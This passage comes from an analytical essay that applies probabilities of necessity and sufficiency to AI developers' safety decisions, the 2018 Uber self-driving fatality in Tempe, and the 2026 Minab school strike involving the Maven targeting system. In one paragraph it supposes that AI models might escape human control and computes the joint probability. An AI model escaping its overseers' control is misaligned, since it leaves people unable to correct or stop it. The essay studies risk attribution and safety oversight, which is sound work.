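| Attacker used both: firm A | 0 | yes | 1/2 |
| Attacker used both: firm B | 0 | yes | 1/2 |
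| Attacker used only A: firm A | 0 | yes | 1 |
| Attacker used only A: firm B | 0 | no | 0 |

PN is 0 throughout because it depends only on whether the disaster would have happened anyway. The other two measures take account of how it happened, which is closer to how most people assign blame. But the modeller gets the second pair of results only by including variables for which model the attacker used. If the equations covered only the two releases and the disaster, each firm would still get 1/2. The answer therefore depends on how much detail the modeller includes, and for open weights there may be no record of which model the attacker used.

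Responsibility also shrinks as more firms join in. With 15 equivalent releases, each firm's degree of responsibility is 1/15, so a firm can look less responsible just because others copied it. Under Halpern's 2015 revision of the definition, only the two releases together are a cause, and each is part of that cause, which brings this repair closer to assessing the group. A planner can't use any of these versions to work out how many disasters a firm would prevent by holding back. In the two-firm example, it would prevent none unless the other firm also held back.

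### Whether a redundant safeguard protects anybody

The companies base their argument on that last figure. If firm B has released without protections, firm A's protections leave the annual risk at 1.5%. Those protections also cost money, slow the firm down and may send customers to its less careful rival. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues accept that the argument seems reasonable at first. It is correct for a single firm that can't influence the others, if the danger is the same with one model as with two.

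They doubt that a company can establish it is in this position. The company would have to show that the rival's model has reached a dangerous level, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that relaxing its own safeguards would add no meaningful risk. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while still unsure whether the model needed them. A rival may also keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider who tests its model may not notice them all.

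A firm that misjudges a rival can add substantial risk by relaxing its own protections. Suppose firm A is 80% sure that firm B's model is just as capable and has no effective protection. If firm A is right, relaxing its own protections adds no risk. If it is wrong, the annual risk rises by 1.2 percentage points. The expected increase is therefore 0.24 points, which nearly doubles the original 0.3%, even though most people would call firm A fairly confident.

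Even if a firm assesses its rival's model accurately, its own release may still add risk, because attackers might not know that the rival's model can help them or might find it hard to use. Suppose each model accounts for half of the added risk of 1.2 percentage points, and a quarter of the risk from firm A's model would disappear without it because some attackers would not switch to the rival's. The risk without firm A's release would then be 1.35%, and its FAR would be 0.10 instead of 0. The two models might also be more dangerous together than either is alone.

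The argument is weakest for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice or help with a suicide attempt. Someone who gets bad advice from firm A's chatbot might not have asked firm B's. Williams and her co-authors make a similar point about loss of control. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, so each has a probability of necessity of about 0.5. They also note that no airline could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures on the grounds that a competitor had killed more people. The airline comparison fits harms that grow with the number of users, since an airline mostly endangers its own passengers, but it fits less well when an attacker can choose between two equally helpful models.

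A firm's restraint may also influence its rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that responsible practices spread because other companies want to attract the same staff and customers. Amodei runs Anthropic, and his evidence is mostly his own experience of recruiting. But even a small effect could matter. If there is a one-in-four chance that firm B would follow firm A in holding back, the expected risk when firm A holds back is 1.2%, and the FAR of firm A's release is 0.2. This conflicts somewhat with Anthropic's own policy, which stresses how little one developer can achieve alone.

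Relaxing protections could also create legal trouble, because a company that once guarded against a danger would find it hard to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Small increases in risk can add up as companies relax their protections one after another, just as they can over a series of open releases. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival would slow this process, but OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards as the rival weakened its own.

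## A fatal self-driving crash and weak oversight

The AI disasters in the last three cases are hypothetical, so nobody can check the probabilities against a real event. On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. One death is far less harm than an epidemic, but investigators had the car's sensor data, video of the employee who was supposed to supervise it, and the company's records. They concluded that weak oversight by the company and the state had contributed to the crash.

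### The last six seconds

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk, and the car was travelling at 44 mph. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next four seconds the software reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded its record of her movements, so it could not predict her path. Its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

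The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, to avoid violent stops after false alarms, and not to brake hard at all if a collision had become unavoidable. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to take over. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

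The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed to the crash through poor procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it blamed on an inadequate safety culture. It also listed as contributing factors the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

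Uber's cars had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even these occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones in less than a year. Investigators found no sign that anybody had reviewed this operator's recordings. On the fatal trip, she was looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car. Arizona did not ask companies for an application or safety plan if they tested with somebody inside the vehicle.

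### Replaying the crash with the brakes on

The car was a Volvo with a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched this system off whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radars might interfere and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 runs, keeping the car's known position and speed but varying the woman's walking speed and angle based on the video. The car avoided her in 17 runs and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

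This is nearly a direct calculation of the probability of necessity (PN) of disabling the brakes, and it follows Pearl's three steps. The video and sensor data narrow down the background conditions, the engineers change one thing, and the simulation shows the result. If the 20 variations are equally likely, PN for the collision is 17/20, or 0.85. Unlike getting PN from p1 and p0, as with the heatwave, this calculation doesn't require exogeneity or monotonicity, but it does require an accurate simulation.

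PN for the death is higher, because people usually survive an impact at less than 10 mph. If one in ten such impacts were fatal, PN would be 1 − 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.985.

Both figures are probably too high. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. If they had a one-in-five chance of missing a woman in dark clothes with a bicycle, PN for the collision drops to 0.8 × 0.85, or 0.68. In the 17 successful runs, the braking gave her time to walk out of the car's path, so the car might still have hit her if she had frozen. The results are also hard to reconcile with the system's stated limit for pedestrians, a speed reduction of at most 28 mph. That would slow the car from 44 mph to 16 mph, but the results include speeds below 10 mph.

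Volvo had an interest in a good result, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, tested the same model on a closed course with a moving dummy and a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. The NTSB concluded that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

The simulation also leaves out the interference between the radars. Uber solved that problem after the crash by changing the frequency of its own radars and working with Volvo on which system should have priority. Simply leaving the factory brakes on in March 2018 might have worked less well. Even so, a PN of 0.68 is comfortably above the one half that a civil court requires. (US law bars anyone from using an NTSB report as evidence in a claim for damages, so a claimant would have to prove the point in another way.)

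### Several necessary causes at once

A simple structural model of the crash has three equations:

collision = woman crosses AND software fails to brake AND factory brakes are off AND operator looks away

operator looks away = operator is tempted by her phone AND Uber does not check

Uber does not check = Uber neglects safety AND Arizona demands no safety plan

If these equations were exactly right, every factor in them would have a PN of 1. The evidence is less tidy:

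| Factor | Evidence about the world without it | PN for the collision |
|---|---|---|
| The woman's crossing | The car would have had nobody to hit | 1 |
| The operator's distraction | An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice and react | perhaps 0.9 |
| The disabled factory brakes | The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations | 0.85 |
| The software of March 2018 | In Uber's simulation, its September 2018 software braked in time | near 1 |

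The 0.9 is a guess, because the NTSB says only that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact. The last figure depends on a simulation by the company responsible for the software. The four figures add up to well over 3, for the same reason that the PNs for smoking and asbestos added up to more than 1. They don't justify calling the operator's distraction the probable cause and everything else a contributing factor.

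Estimating PN for weak oversight involves earlier links in the causal chain, which nobody has simulated. Suppose that regular reviews of the recordings would have had a 0.8 probability of catching the operator's phone use, that whoever drove afterwards would have had a 0.8 probability of watching the road, and that an attentive operator would have had a 0.9 probability of avoiding the woman. PN for Uber's failure to review the recordings is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.58. If a demand from Arizona would have had a 0.5 probability of making Uber carry out these reviews, PN for the state's weak oversight is 0.29. On these invented figures, only Uber's failure meets the "but for" test, because only its PN is above 0.5.

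### The match and the oxygen

The probability of sufficiency (PS) can rank causes that were all necessary, such as the match and the oxygen in a fire. When an event requires all of several independent factors, the PS of each is the probability that all the others are present.

This ranking gives an uncomfortable result for the Tempe crash. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the car's path on one trip in 10,000, the operator is looking down 34% of the time, and the software and the disabled brakes never help. On a single trip, the woman's crossing has a PS of 0.34, the operator's distraction 0.0001 and the disabled brakes 0.000034. The ranking therefore treats the dead woman's crossing as the trigger, like the match in a fire, and everything Uber did as a background condition, like the oxygen. The 0.34 is too high, since many of the operator's glances were short, but a lower figure would hardly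 change the order.

The order depends on looking at one trip. Uber's decision about the brakes applied to its whole fleet, which had driven that route about 50,000 times. Over 50,000 trips, the chance that at least one pedestrian steps out in front of a distracted operator is

1 − (1 − 0.000034)^50,000

or about 0.82. That is the PS of the decision over the whole period, assuming that the factory brakes would have prevented every such collision. A standing condition looks harmless on any one occasion and dangerous over many. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the sequence of events was predictable "except for the exact time and place".

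People's ordinary judgements resemble the single-trip ranking. The philosopher Joshua Knobe and others have found in experiments that when an event needed several factors, people tend to name the abnormal one as its cause. In one story, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist, who later needs one and has none left. The department allows assistants, but not professors, to take pens, and most people say the professor caused the problem.

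"Abnormal" can mean either unusual or contrary to a rule, and whether weak oversight counts as abnormal depends on which meaning is used. In June 2019, 21 US states had no rules at all on testing automated vehicles, so Arizona's lack of scrutiny was not unusual. Someone looking for an unusual factor will therefore overlook it, while someone who thinks a transport department ought to examine such tests will see a breach of duty and call it a cause. PN and PS don't determine which standard to apply. The comparison with oxygen is also misleading in one respect, because a state can demand a safety plan, whereas nobody can remove the oxygen from a house.

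### What "better oversight" would have changed

PN compares what happened with a definite alternative, and "better oversight" could mean many different things:

| Alternative | Likely effect on the fatal trip | PN for its absence |
|---|---|---|
| A written promise to obey the rules | Little, as Arizona had no process for checking the promises it required for driverless cars | close to 0 |
| An alarm when the operator looks away | Depends on how soon it sounds | unclear |
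| A second employee in the car | Somebody else might have seen the woman or discouraged the phone use | probably high |
| Factory brakes left on | The car avoids her in most simulations | 0.85 |
| Experts review a safety plan before any testing | Depends on what the experts demand | unknown |

After the crash, Uber installed an alarm that sounds when an operator has looked away for several seconds. Whether such an alarm would have prevented the crash could depend on the exact delay. The operator in Tempe looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, and the car could have stopped in time only if she had braked hard at least 2 seconds before it. An alarm after 2 seconds would have left her 2 seconds to look up, understand and brake, while an alarm after 4 seconds would have left her none. Either alarm might have broken her habit of looking down earlier in the evening, when one of her glances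 lasted 26.5 seconds.

An intervention can also have a high PN just because it would have changed the timing of events. If Arizona had made Uber fill in a form that had no safety benefit but delayed the car by a minute, the car would not have encountered the woman in the road. The absence of the form would then have a PN close to 1, just as anything that reshuffles the weather has a high PN for a particular heatwave. To avoid this, investigators can define the event more broadly, as any fatal crash with a pedestrian during Uber's tests in Arizona, and estimate p1 and p0. Alternatively, they can hold the timing fixed and change only what the oversight was supposed to change, as Volvo's engineers did with the brakes.

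### The path from oversight to the crash

Weak oversight contributed to the crash only by failing to prevent other causes, and it may have done so along several paths. The estimate of 0.29 for Arizona counted only the path through the operator. Suppose there is also a 0.4 probability that a state review would have made Uber keep the factory brakes on. That path alone gives 0.4 × 0.85, or 0.34. If the two paths are independent, adding the second to the diagram raises PN for the state's weak oversight to 1 − 0.71 × 0.66, or 0.53, which is above the threshold for "more probable than not".

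Pearl considered PN and PS too crude for causes that work in several stages. His example is a desert traveller with two enemies. One poisons the traveller's water. The other, unaware of the poison, shoots a hole in the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst. Each enemy's act has a PN of 0, because the other would have killed him anyway. We have to know what happened between their acts and his death to see that the shooter killed him.

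Yuta Kawakami and Jin Tian developed mediated probabilities of causation, which divide an effect according to whether it passes through a chosen intermediate step. Suppose a state review would have prevented 530 of 1,000 crashes like the one in Tempe. For each of the 530, the analyst asks whether the crash would still have happened if oversight had stayed weak but the operator had behaved as she would have under a review. In 288 cases it would not, so the PN of 0.53 splits into 0.29 through the operator and 0.24 by other paths. Choosing the brakes as the intermediate step gives 0.34 through the brakes and 0.19 by other paths. The operator and brake paths overlap, because in some cases a change in either would have prevented the crash. The split makes the estimate more informative but requires further assumptions, because nobody can observe how an operator would have behaved under a review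 that did not take place.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different approach, called Probabilistic Causal Impact. Its main example is a bank that checks the credit of most men but rejects most women without a check. Alice has bad credit, but the bank rejects her without checking it. PN is 0.18 for her credit and only 0.045 for her gender, because if she had been a man, the bank would probably have checked her credit and rejected her for that. This ranking is plainly wrong, since her credit played no part in the bank's decision.

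Their remedy is to keep some intermediate facts as they were. For example, if Alice had been a man and still had not failed a credit check, she would have got the loan. The method draws background conditions at random, then picks some factors to change and some intermediate facts to hold fixed. It runs the model with the chosen factors at their actual values and again with alternative values, and counts the draw if the event happens only in the first run. The score is the average over many draws, which is 0.263 for Alice's gender and 0.199 for her credit.

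The method is related to the degree of responsibility used for rival companies' releases, but it averages over many settings instead of looking for one that makes the factor decisive. An analyst can also give less weight to freak circumstances. Urbaniak and colleagues imagine a lit match that falls far from a petrol station but sets fire to a squirrel's tail, and the squirrel then runs to the pumps. They think whoever dropped the match is less responsible than somebody who dropped one beside a pump.

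In the Tempe case, holding facts fixed only partly solves the problem of the pointless form. Suppose an analyst takes the background as known, changes one factor at a time and holds the timing fixed in half of the draws. The missing form then scores 0.5, because it matters only when the timing can change. The disabled brakes score 0.85 whether or not the timing is fixed. Ranking the brakes above the form is sensible, but the form's 0.5 comes entirely from the analyst's choice of how often to fix the timing. If the timing were always fixed, the form would score 0.

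Another drawback for accident investigators is that the method draws background conditions according to how common they are in general, not how well they fit the known facts. Alice's score therefore includes draws in which the bank did check her credit. Investigators with video of a crash would want to rule out conditions the video contradicts first, as PN does. The method also needs a complete causal model. Engineers can write one for the car's brakes, but nobody has one for how Uber would have responded to a stricter regulator.

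### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission put the death toll at 157. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, a targeting system made by the US company Palantir, had recommended the site.

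The alleged causes resemble those in Tempe. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report relaying US press coverage from September, Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI. The military had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

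Palantir's reply is about its duties, and it could be entirely right even if the strike would not have happened without Maven. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a human made the final decision, and he could also be right even if the strike depended on Maven. A human was in the driver's seat in Tempe too, and that did not lower the PN of the disabled brakes.

If the strike needed both an outdated entry and a failure to notice that it was outdated, each could have a PN close to 1. The PN of relying on AI depends on what staff would have done without Maven. They might have checked recent images and seen the football pitch, or they might have taken the same entry from the database and approved the same target. To judge which is more likely, investigators would need to know what Maven displayed, who approved the target and how long they spent on it. Records of how often staff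 caught outdated entries when they chose targets by hand would also help.

None of this is public. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an independent investigation began in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon had still not released them in late November. Until it releases them, PN for the reliance on AI could be anything from 0 to 1.
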